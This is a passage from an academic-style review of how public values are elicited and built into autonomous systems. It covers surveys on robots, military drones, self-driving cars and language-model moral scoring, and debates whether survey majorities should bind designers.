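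Participants were most willing to tolerate violations of freedom and least willing to tolerate violations of social norms, with privacy in between. This order was the same when the researchers repeated the study with a human in place of the robot, so it does not reflect a special attitude to robots. Participants took longer to respond when the violation was more serious.

When participants explained why they had rejected an action, they raised concerns about autonomy, data protection and the norms of the household. These explanations support the researchers' view that participants rejected actions because of the intended values, rather than out of a general dislike of the robot. They also show that freedom mattered to some participants, even though people tolerated violations of it more than violations of any other value.

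We cannot learn why some people accepted an action from the reasons others gave for rejecting it. Someone on a diet may accept a robot hiding her biscuits because she cares little about freedom, or because she is glad of the help. Ciupinska and colleagues conclude that people tend to put social norms ahead of other principles, but that follows only if the scenarios violated each value equally seriously. If the robot was very rude in the scenarios about norms and only slightly bossy in those about freedom, people who cared equally about both would have produced the same ranking.

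### Labels that shape the result

A classifier can only detect values that are on its list, and it may detect them in text that doesn't express them. The moral foundations dictionary, for example, lists "contagious" as a word for the violation of sanctity. Szép and colleagues collected their tweets in April 2021, during the pandemic. A politician who warned about a contagious virus at that time would probably have moved closer to sanctity without saying anything about purity.

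Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) ran into related problems in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, which analysed how 1,500 English-speaking online workers wanted an AI language model to behave. Respondents answered in their own words, writing about 40 words on average. A researcher and a language model each labelled all the answers with a list of values adapted from Schwartz's theory, and a second person labelled a tenth of them.

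Agreement between the two people was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a person and the model on the same answers was 0.55, so the model was about as close to a human reader as another human was. But the model applied labels more freely, so it found more values overall. The first researcher had seen the model's results before she finished her own labelling, and she thinks they made her more alert to requests for obedience. The second person worked without seeing them.

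The most common request, mentioned by 49% of respondents, was for truthfulness. Some of them wanted claims backed by expert consensus, while others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or objected to censorship. These requests could conflict, so telling an AI system to be "truthful" would not settle what it should do. Another label, which combined national security and family, applied to 21% of answers. It covered requests to keep content suitable for children, to avoid helping terrorists and to put human safety first. A designer who saw only the label would misunderstand what these people had asked for.

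Researchers can reduce this problem by reading the texts before they settle on a list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did so with 400 answers, and then added labels for sounding human and for seeking a relationship with the user. Sounding human was one of the most divisive topics. Of the people who mentioned it, 57% wanted AI to seem human and 33% did not. The Dutch annotators likewise drew their 18 values from what residents had written. A language model that built its own list from the AI survey did well at first, but its labels became too broad or repetitive as it processed more answers. It also helps if the software can label a text as expressing none of the values, as the Dutch classifier could.

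Better labeling of people's reasons cannot recover values they don't mention. Only 2% of respondents asked for privacy, but many others may want it and take it for granted, or may not have thought of it in a survey that typically took 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend asking people directly about specific values and telling them about possible trade-offs, including evidence that a warmer AI model is less accurate.

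### Reasons made up afterwards

Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use if people's reasons had little to do with their choices. Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for arguments to support them. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested a similar idea in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). Participants filled in a paper survey of moral opinions, and a magician's trick reversed the meaning of two of the statements after they had answered. When participants went back over their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original answers.

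Those arguments cannot explain the original answers. A researcher who labelled the arguments would have attributed recognisable values to people who had taken the other side a few minutes earlier. The experiment shows that a fluent and sincere reason is weak evidence of what led to a choice. It doesn't show that all reasons are like this, since participants did notice some of the reversals.

Liscio and colleagues reply that they are not trying to model how individuals reach moral decisions. They treat valuing as a matter of deliberation, which can make public participation more legitimate. Their answer, like that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, helps a municipality that wants to know which arguments its residents would defend, but not an engineer who has to predict behaviour.

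When a person's reason conflicts with their choice, the choice can be the less reliable of the two. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between survey participants and language models. Twelve of the models' responses contained factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant preferred the answer with the most mistakes. People who ask for truth and then pick a false answer may not have spotted the errors. In that case, a developer who trained a model on their choices would teach it something those people did not want.

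The most useful test of people's reasons is whether they predict what people do when circumstances change. Researchers could collect written reasons from people like Anna and Ben, then announce that independent judges will control the remote police device. If those who wrote about abuse become more willing to accept the device and those who wrote about freedom do not, the reasons contain information that the original choices lacked, even if people put them into words only after choosing.

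A program that interviews people could run this test during the conversation. It could ask Ben to imagine that judges control the device, instead of asking him again why he objects, and then check whether his answer changes.

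## Building elicited values into autonomous systems

If Ben accepts the remote police device once judges control it, engineers know to build a device that stops a car only after receiving a judge's electronic authorisation. Designers can also use public values more directly, by writing the weights from a survey into the software that makes a machine's decisions.

### From a value to a design feature

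*Value sensitive design* is a method for taking people's values into account from the start of a design project. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and her colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards. Dignum explains that the method assumes no design is free of values, so designers do better to identify theirs and state them openly. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) calls it the most mature approach to including human values in software engineering, and notes that it led to a standard by IEEE, an association of engineers.

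*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) sets out the steps. Designers turn an abstract value into norms, which state what the technology must be able to do to support the value. They then turn each norm into a requirement that engineers can build. For an armed drone, the result might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Accountability |
| Norm | Investigators can find out afterwards what the drone attacked |
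| Requirement | The drone records every strike on video |

Disagreements are easier to discuss in this form, because a critic can accept the value and still reject the norm or the requirement. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) describes how designers can make the links explicit by stating that meeting a requirement "counts as" serving the norm in a particular context. Engineers can then test the requirement, even continuously while the machine is in use, and report how far the machine fulfils the value.

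Such a test checks only the last step. A drone that records every strike passes the test, but it does little for accountability if nobody watches the recordings. The hard part of the method is turning abstract values into concrete requirements, and *Designing Value-Based Platforms* reports that a systematic review found only two studies that dealt with it.

Value sensitive design also uses a broad notion of value. Friedman and her colleagues define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, which includes comfort and national self-reliance as well as liberty. A survey in this tradition can therefore produce a ranking in which few of the values are moral in the narrower sense.

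### A submarine and a drone on a budget

In spring 2023, researchers asked 1,980 Australians to improve the design of two autonomous military machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. The sample was close to representative in age, gender and education. The survey was a participatory value evaluation, like the energy consultation in Friesland, so participants had a fixed budget and explained their choices in writing. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaign groups helped select the machines, the values and the features on offer.

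Before the design tasks, participants said whether they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets; 54% did and 33% did not.

The submarine could already detonate a mine without asking anyone if it was 99% sure that it had found one. Participants could pay for more human control, more sonar sensors, more parts from Australia and its allies, or more batteries. They chose these levels of human control:

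| Human control of the submarine | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None added | 31% |
| Asks permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| Always asks permission | 6% |
| Asks permission and is monitored every hour | 1% |

For the drone, they could buy any of seven features within the budget. The most popular were video recordings of bombings (40%), an emergency communication system (39%) and extra batteries (32%). Human-assisted decision making came next, at 28%.

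The researchers then used a latent class analysis to sort participants by their pattern of choices.

| Machine | Share | Typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine | 69% | A moderate amount of everything |
| Submarine | 15% | Many batteries, almost no human control |
| Submarine | 8% | Mainly human control |
| Submarine | 9% | No improvements at all |
| Drone | 58% | No human-assisted decisions; often batteries or video |
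| Drone | 23% | Always emergency communication; human-assisted decisions in 44% of cases |
| Drone | 19% | Nearly always human-assisted decisions, never emergency communication |

People's general opinion of autonomous weapons predicted these choices only weakly. In the drone group that never chose human-assisted decisions, 59% supported autonomous weapons, compared with 45% in the group that nearly always chose them. Opponents chose many different combinations of features. The survey asked them how to improve a drone, not whether to build it, so their choices don't show that they accepted the machines. Some of the 9% who left the submarine unchanged may have been refusing to help with a weapon, though others may have struggled with the sliders or lost interest.

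### Human control as protection against error

Many participants wrote that they wanted human control so that someone could check the drone's target, because they feared it would bomb innocent people. One worried that it might mistake a party boat for an attacker. In the submarine task, people who left the machine to act alone often wrote that this was fine as long as it worked well, and some had bought better sensors and batteries for that purpose. Others pointed out that a mistake deep under water would endanger few people. Of those who had added no human control to the submarine, 23% bought it for the drone.

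These participants valued human control as a way to reduce mistakes, and would give it up if better equipment could prevent mistakes instead. The researchers had presented human control as a value in itself, and had included video recording mainly for accountability. But participants often wanted the recordings to settle disputes about what had happened, or to improve the drone. An engineer who knew only which features people had bought would have misunderstood the reasons for both choices.

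A small group rejected full automation in strong terms, often because they expected intelligent machines to get out of control. This expectation is also a belief about consequences, though more batteries would not change it. Someone who wrote only that she opposed full automation may have valued human control for its own sake.

The written reasons are better evidence on this point than the choices. With a fixed budget, every battery leaves less money for human control, so people who buy many batteries will tend to buy little control even if they don't see one as a substitute for the other. For a stronger test, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the drone is more accurate and see whether fewer of them pay for human control than in the other half.

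The prices also shaped the results. The researchers set them with the help of experts, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of the options. Suppose a participant has 100 points to spend. Human control costs 60 and is worth 5 to her, while three other features cost 30 and are worth 3 each. She can buy control and one other feature, worth 8 in total, or all three others, worth 9, so she leaves out control even though she values it more than any other single feature. If control cost 40, she would buy it with two of the others, for a total value of 11. The 28% who chose human-assisted decisions for the drone are therefore the share who thought that feature worth its price, and a much larger share may consider it important.

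The descriptions participants read also affected their choices. They were told that the drone had struck its intended target in 98% of cases, which gave those who believed it less reason to pay for a human check. Some of the demand for emergency communication came from people who remembered losing phone and internet connections during bushfires, and had little to do with how a drone should choose its targets.

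### The cost of a car's mistakes

A self-driving car can protect a pedestrian only if its software recognises that someone is there. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public how bad different recognition mistakes would be.

The software typically estimates how likely it is that part of a camera image shows a street, a person or something else, and then reports the most likely answer. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that an object is street and a 40% chance that it is a dog. The standard rule reports "street". This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a moral choice even if no engineer made it deliberately. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there, the expected costs are

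reporting "street": 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

reporting "dog": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

and the car should report the dog. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 200 and 100 would lead to the same report.

In an online survey, 520 people rated how much worse various mistakes would be than confusing a car with a bus, on a scale from 1 to 1 million. They were randomly assigned to imagine being either a passenger in the car or someone outside it. Those who imagined being outside the car gave mistaking a person for open road an average rating of about 320,000, compared with about 55,000 among those who imagined being passengers.

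Chan and colleagues put the ratings into a recognition program and tested it on street photographs. The version using the outsiders' ratings overlooked more people, the opposite of what a designer would expect.

| Source of the costs | People overlooked within braking distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 745 |
| People imagining themselves outside the car | 607 |
| People imagining themselves as passengers | 534 |

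This is probably because the outsiders also gave higher ratings to the reverse mistake, seeing a person where there is none. Only the ratios between ratings matter, so this offset some of the effect of their concern for pedestrians. Ratings from women and men showed the same reversal. Women rated overlooking a person as far worse than men did, but the program overlooked 599 people with the women's ratings and 550 with the men's.

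All the public ratings did better than the standard rule at detecting people, but they also produced more false alarms, which could make a car brake for no reason. The reversal also means that designers cannot assume a value will be preserved when it is turned into numbers. Participants found the survey challenging on average, and one reported struggling to take the position of an AI. The scale suited the software, which responds only to very large differences in cost, better than it suited the respondents. Chan and colleagues do not recommend using these ratings in real cars.

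### A moral formula for cars

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a complete formula that a car could use to choose between actions. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant chose between two actions, or neither, 24 times. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, how much of their life the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and damage to the environment.

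The resulting formula has two stages. If one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car picks the less harmful one, regardless of other factors. If both actions would cause at most a minor injury, or both would cause a serious injury or death, the car adds up the weights of all six features for each action and picks the action with the higher total. It uses one set of weights for serious harm and another for minor harm.

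The main experiment could test only the weights, not the priority rule. Participants never saw a minor injury set against a serious one, because the researchers expected serious harm to outweigh everything else. The rule is plausible, but the researchers based it on a pilot study, in which physical harm had dominated people's choices.

The weights can also lead to strange decisions. Among actions that cause serious harm, a death lowers an action's value by 1.15 compared with a severe injury (0.455 + 0.697), while breaking traffic law lowers it by at least 1.24. All else being equal, a car that followed these weights literally would let someone die rather than commit a minor traffic offence that would leave the person severely injured. Participants would probably be appalled, since all of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, but only 13% said so about the law, and 21%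 thought it should never consider the law. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which makes individual weights unreliable, and Gros and colleagues later removed or merged some of them. They present the formula as a first step and plan to show people simulated decisions together with the reasons for them, which could catch decisions like this one.

The simplified formula predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better partly because participants disagreed, and a single set of weights cannot fit people who want different things. Agreement between participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though most were students of similar age. Gros and colleagues suggest that future work could divide people into groups and estimate a separate formula for each.

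### Weighing several moral outlooks

In 2021, Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus proposed a way to combine such groups in one machine. They started from a philosophical account of moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory a probability, multiply that probability by the value the theory assigns to an action, and choose the action with the highest total. Their method replaces the theories with classes of people, which a latent class model estimates from survey choices. The machine uses each class's share of the population as the probability that its outlook is right.

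Suppose 60% of people belong to a class that gives action A a value of +1, and 40% to a class that gives it −4. Both give action B a value of 0. The total for A is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0

so the machine does B, although the larger class prefers A. The argument for this result is that the minority objects to A much more strongly than the majority wants it, and a simple vote would ignore that.

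The 4 and the 1 are hard to compare because the numbers in a choice model have no units, and their size depends partly on how consistently people answer, as in the invented group of drivers with half-sized weights. The majority class would choose A over B 73% of the time, and the minority class would choose B 98% of the time. The minority may feel more strongly, or its members may just be following a simple rule that makes their answers very consistent. If the true strength of their objection is −1, the total for A becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the machine does A.

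Researchers could rescale the values so that every class has the same distance between its best and worst options. With only two options, this turns the method into a majority vote. The result can differ from a majority vote when there is a compromise, such as option C below.

| Option | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Total | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −4 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
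| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

C wins with or without rescaling, so the designer does not need to know which class feels more strongly. Designers can therefore avoid some of the problem by looking for options that no class strongly opposes.

A class that treats something as an absolute limit causes more problems in a weighted sum. The two-class model gave 23% of Dutch commuters an enormous taboo penalty, although the true share is probably smaller. That penalty would outweigh the preferences of the other 77% in almost every case involving a taboo exchange.

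This method also gives the same result as ordinary averaging if each class's value is a weighted sum of the same features, because adding up the classes is then equivalent to using a single set of weights averaged over them. The classes are most useful for showing designers which cases people disagree about. A machine could refer those cases to a person if it had enough time, which a car about to crash would not have.

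### Letting the public vote

Voting avoids the problem of scales because it needs only each person's ranking. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a car facing a dilemma should in effect hold an election among the public. People can't vote in the fraction of a second before a crash, so the system predicts their votes from a model of their preferences learned beforehand. The researchers built a version using answers from 1.3 million people who had played the Moral Machine.

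They also proposed that a good voting rule should not choose B over A when A "swap-dominates" B. This means that every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In the example with three options, 60% of people rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Exchanging A and B in the majority's ranking produces the minority's ranking, which is less common, so A swap-dominates B. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on this work and studies further efficiency conditions of the same kind.

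A would win by 60% to 40% in a vote against either of the other options, even if the minority considered it a catastrophe. Differences in the scale of people's weights can also return unnoticed. If the system models society by averaging individual weights, people who answer very consistently will have larger weights and so more influence on the prediction. Because the votes are predictions based on the original dilemmas, any feature missing from those dilemmas is also missing from the election. The Moral Machine players could not say that gender should make no difference, and holding an election among models of them does not add that option.

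### Options that a group may block

A designer can ask which options society should rule out, rather than which one is best. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, call the result *collective consent*. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. Dong and colleagues describe three grounds for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For example, when everyone accepts some options, there is little reason to allow one that some people reject.

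The protection for minorities lets a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to that option is larger than the share of people who are outside the group. In the running example, suppose each class finds its last choice unacceptable.

| Option | Group that objects | Share of options it prefers | Share of people outside the group | Blocked? |
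|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 40% | 67% | 60% | Yes |
| B | The 60% | 67% | 40% | Yes |
| C | Nobody | – | – | No |

Only the compromise is left. If the minority had been 30% of the population instead, it could not have blocked A, because 70% of people would have been outside the group. The rule uses rankings and judgements of acceptability but never adds one person's values to another's, so it doesn't need a common scale.

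This rule can still let through an option that hardly anyone accepts, if the people who reject it prefer different alternatives. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a version in which the fewer people accept an option, the more power a group has to block it. Every option that survives has the support of at least half the population. A group making up 10% of the population can force out up to about 11% of the options, and a group making up 40% can force out up to two thirds.

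They tested the rules on several datasets, including preferences from the Moral Machine and from a survey of 301 people about kidney patients. In 37 of 60 tests on the kidney data, a simple majority requirement let through an option that a minority should have been able to block. In all 60, the basic minority rule let through an option that less than half the population supported. The combined version avoided both problems.

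The results for the kidney and Moral Machine data show how the rules behave, but they are not evidence of what the public would consent to. For these two datasets, Dong and colleagues used each person's weights to infer which options that person accepted, for instance by counting a kidney patient as acceptable if the weighted sum was above zero. But people who prefer one patient to another may find it acceptable to treat either. A designer would have to ask people directly which options they find acceptable, and then consider strategic answers. The analysis assumes that people answer truthfully, but someone who understood the blocking rule might call every option except her favourite unacceptable.

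### Scoring language models against the public average

Researchers also use public answers to evaluate machines that already exist. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on thousands of newly generated crash dilemmas. For each model, he calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for human players, such as how much more often it spared the young than the old. A model's score is its distance from the human averages:

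distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the model's effects and the human effects)

On average, a model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, was about 21% closer to the public. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, especially the smaller ones.

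Takemoto describes the score as a measure of moral alignment, but stresses that this means alignment with the average preferences of the Moral Machine's mostly Western players, not with a universal standard. He adds that nobody has yet tested whether a shorter distance means better moral judgement in practice.

There is good reason for doubt, because the score counts a difference of 0.1 equally on every feature. A model that favors humans over pets slightly less than the players do could be the same distance from them as one that favors women over men slightly less, although most people would be more worried by the first. A model that gave gender no weight would also get a worse score than one that copied the players' slight preference for women, although Bigman and Gray's respondents overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender.

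## Whether public values should bind the designer

Takemoto's score uses the public's average answer as the target for a machine. Suppose a better survey removed every doubt about that answer in an imaginary country. After thinking about the question and having the option of choosing equality, 70% of people there still want a car to spare an executive rather than a homeless person if it must hit one of them. Engineers would then know what the public values, but they would still have to decide whether the car should act on it.

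The example is plausible. The Moral Machine's effect for social status was 0.35, meaning players spared the high-status group about two times out of three.

### No "ought" from a survey

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, apply Hume's point about "is" and "ought" to machines. They note that "values" can mean what people see as desirable, which researchers can observe, or the ethical principles people should follow, which observation alone cannot supply. An argument that goes from one to the other has a gap:

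1. Most people want cars to spare executives before homeless people.
2. Therefore, cars ought to spare executives before homeless people.

A survey only describes what people think, so it can't show by itself what a machine ought to do, however large the sample. A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences people show. Kim and colleagues reject that premise because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, for example, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

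In a choice model, utility measures only what people prefer, and a preference based on prejudice counts as much as any other. Utilitarian philosophers use the word for something good in itself, such as happiness. Showing that a policy maximises utility in the first sense therefore doesn't strengthen the case for following people's preferences.

Designers who leave out the worst preferences are no longer relying on observation alone. Kim and colleagues call the Moral Machine's omission of race an ethical choice. They want designers to justify their principles independently and then use observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. For example, a principle might forbid exposing people to risks they have not consented to. A survey could not justify that principle, but it could help show what people consent to. The answers would have to be sincere, but they would not have to express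 moral values.

The objection is sound, but it shows only that a designer needs a moral premise and that a very broad one is wrong. The examples of cheating and slavery do not refute a narrower premise, such as that a machine should do what the people it affects prefer, provided that reasonable people disagree and nobody's rights are at stake.

### Prejudice and ignorance

Some preferences look unfit to follow whatever the premise. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) reports that, in smaller studies of crash and trolley dilemmas, many people put compatriots before foreigners and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. Following people's behaviour instead would be no safer. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) cites research suggesting that drivers'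 willingness to yield at a crosswalk can depend on the pedestrian's age, race and gender, and a car trained to imitate those drivers would learn to do the same.

The philosopher John Harris complains that the Moral Machine collected "ill informed, unconsidered preferences", and compares using them to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, reply that philosophers can be wrong as well as majorities. They quote a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who had not yet found evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of question order and framing on moral judgements. The flat-earth comparison also assumes that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone believes, which relativists deny.

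Researchers can reduce ignorance by giving people facts and time to think. Prejudice is harder to remove, because someone can know everything relevant about a homeless man and still value his life less than other people's. The people in the imaginary country have already had time to think, so any reason for overruling them has to come from outside the survey.

### Germany's ethics code

The German ethics commission, a group of experts in ethics, technology and law, gave such a reason when it barred cars from considering personal features. Rule 9 of its 2017 code lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Social status is not on the list, but it is hard to see why a car should be allowed to consider a person's job but not their age. Engineers who followed the rule would ignore the 70%.

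Savulescu and colleagues see the rule as expressing Kantian ethics, which holds that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. If that is its basis, justifying the rule does not require evidence about what the public values or would accept.

Public opinion can still count against the rule. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018), Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues analysed the choices of 189 people in Germany in a virtual-reality driving simulation. When obstacles appeared in both lanes, participants had four seconds to choose a lane, and they took the potential victims' ages into account. Bergmann and colleagues accept that this cannot prove the rule wrong. But they think a norm is justified when people have adjusted their theories and intuitions to each other until they fit, a state the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective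 equilibrium*. A rule that conflicts with widespread intuitions may not have reached that state. However, four seconds is too short for much reflection, and the participants were 24 years old on average.

The code also contains two rules that are in tension: it allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but prohibits offsetting victims against one another. If a car must hit either one person or five, the first rule seems to favor hitting the one, but the second seems to bar the car from comparing the numbers. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine team suspects that the experts combined two contradictory opinions. Savulescu and colleagues read the code as forbidding cars only from changing course to sacrifice someone uninvolved, which would make the conflict smaller. Bonnefon, a member of the Moral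 Machine team, sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists, but regrets that citizens could not voice their preferences, especially when the specialists disagreed.

### Reasons to consult the public anyway

Designers have to choose some trade-off even if they never consult anyone. Himmelreich's example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. Suppose one such turn in ten million injures someone. A single driver could ignore that risk, but a fleet making 100 million left turns a day would injure about ten people daily. Sending the cars around the block would prevent many of these injuries but lengthen journeys. Either choice builds somebody's values into the car, though not necessarily the public's.

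Moral theory can't easily replace the public's values, because the theories disagree. In the trolley case, utilitarians would divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five. Some deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rights as well as results, think diverting it is wrong. A strict egalitarian might flip a coin to give all six people an equal chance of survival. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions instead of the public's could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

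Citizens, including pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with self-driving cars, also have a claim to be heard because they bear the risks. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, although other reasons can outweigh it. That support need not express moral values to count, since voters do not have to give their motives either.

A more practical argument is that the public may reject a technology that would save lives, a backlash that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues warn could slow the adoption of beneficial machines in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) studied this risk in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveying 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. They described three rules for unavoidable crashes: save the most lives, save the car's occupants,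 or save the pedestrians. If all cars had to follow the same rule, 55% of the British respondents preferred saving the most lives, while 55% of the Japanese respondents preferred saving the pedestrians.

In Britain, about 77% of respondents were likely to buy a driverless car under at least one of the three rules. Only 47% were likely to buy one if all cars had to save their occupants, and a similar share if all cars had to save the most lives. Suppose that 100 people a year would die if everyone drove themselves, and that each driverless car reduces its share of the deaths by 90%. The number of deaths would then be

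with 77% of drivers switching: 23 + 7.7 ≈ 31

with 47% of drivers switching: 53 + 4.7 ≈ 58

Even if the compulsory rule prevented all of the 4.7 deaths involving driverless cars, 53 people would still die. A rule meant to save the most lives could therefore lead to more deaths by putting buyers off, which Takaguchi and colleagues call the *utility paradox*. They suggest letting owners choose among the three settings, at least at first. But the 77% is only a rough guide to how many would buy a car under that system, because respondents imagined that every car followed the same rule. Some might not want their neighbours to choose a setting that endangers them.

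For this argument, people's answers only have to predict acceptance, so a selfish answer is as useful as a moral one. But people can accept a risk that isn't acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from a 2017 paper by Taebi. People may accept a technology because they lack information or realistic alternatives. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. In the imaginary country, car buyers might readily accept a car that spares executives, but homeless people would bear the extra risk without buying any cars.

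The Moral Machine's team does not want its data translated directly into policy or handed to engineers. In the Behavioral Scientist article, they suggest that policymakers use public views to anticipate reactions, prepare explanations for unpopular decisions, and break ties when experts disagree. Anticipating reactions requires only a forecast, but using public views to break a tie about what is morally right requires a reason to defer to those views, and it is unclear why a habit of answering or a wish to protect oneself should decide a moral question.

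### Testing public answers against ethical theories

In *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019), Savulescu and colleagues first outlined a compromise between obeying the public and ignoring it. Policymakers start by "laundering" the survey data. They remove answers that depend on passing moods or the wording of the question, and check that the sample represents the population. A group that can include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and ordinary citizens then compares the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. The group dismisses any preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. The group's recommendation then goes through the normal democratic process.

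They illustrate this with Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and contractualism. The contractualist asks what people would choose if they did not know which person in the accident they would be. The last row of the table extends their reasoning to social status.

| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Not by swerving into a bystander | Supports | Supports |
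| Young over old | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports |
| Women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Executives over homeless people | Rejects | Rejects, with possible exceptions | Rejects |

A utilitarian might make an exception for someone like a transplant surgeon, whose death could lead to other deaths. But that would be a reason to favour particular skills, not high status in general.

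This method checks whether people's preferences respond to good moral reasons, so it needs answers that express moral values. It is therefore odd that Savulescu and colleagues also want to correct stated preferences in light of behaviour. They cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. While behaviour is clearly the better guide to what people will do, it may be a worse guide to their moral values, because people often fail to live up to them.

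Policymakers could also launder the public's preferences more strictly. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because players who saw only pictures and players who read descriptions gave similar answers. But the option to treat people equally changed answers about gender, fitness and status much more than the format did. If policymakers removed every preference that depends on the available options, they would discard the players' preference for executives before consulting any moral theory.

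The result can also depend on which theories the group consults. In the table, two theories support sparing the young and one rejects it, but adding strict egalitarianism would produce a tie. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for resolving such cases, though they think public attitudes should count for more when moral disagreement is reasonable. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later account of the method, says it is still unclear how to decide whether to revise a theory or an intuition when they conflict.

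### A fair political procedure

Himmelreich argues that participants in the debate treat a collective decision as an individual one. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat is wrong, they would still have to decide whether to regulate it, and might think that a private company has no authority to do so. Similarly, having a correct theory about left turns would not give a carmaker the right to impose it on everyone. A survey can show how much people disagree about mobility and safety, but deciding how to resolve that disagreement is itself a moral question.

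Himmelreich therefore turns to three ideas from political philosophy. *Reasonable pluralism* is the recognition that people often disagree for good reasons, since their experiences differ. Respect for *individual agency* means leaving people some freedom to make their own choices, including mistaken ones. *Legitimate authority* concerns who may decide and why others should comply. He suggests that companies democratise decisions affecting people's liberty, safety or opportunities, for instance through government regulation or public deliberation. Passengers could also set some driving parameters.

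Passenger settings work best when the passenger bears most of the consequences. Someone in a hurry who sets her car to turn left through small gaps also endangers the people in oncoming cars, who have no say in her settings. So the balance between speed and safety in left turns probably needs a common rule, or at least common limits.

Survey answers don't have to express moral values for this approach to work, because Himmelreich thinks people may also pursue their own interests within fair limits. Knowing people's motives would still help. Legislators can respond to a moral objection with arguments, but someone who objects because her commute would get longer may want a better road.

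Himmelreich leaves open how these ideas would work in detail. A fair procedure can also produce an unfair law. If the imaginary country's parliament voted to favour executives, opponents would have to object on grounds other than the procedure. Paulo and colleagues note that in a constitutional democracy, a majority may turn its preferences into law only if the law respects fundamental rights.

### The tyranny of the majority

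The method of combining answers can put a minority at a disadvantage even when no one intends to exploit it. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined Noothigattu and colleagues' proposal to average individuals' weights. They used a simplified model with a majority and a minority, in which everyone within a group has the same weights.

Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with a larger angle between the arrows meaning more disagreement. At 90 degrees, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and at 150 degrees on five sixths. The average is a third arrow, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is

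share = angle between majority and average / angle between majority and minority

A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when the angle is 90 degrees, but only about 13% when it is 150 degrees. So the more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls below its proportionate share.

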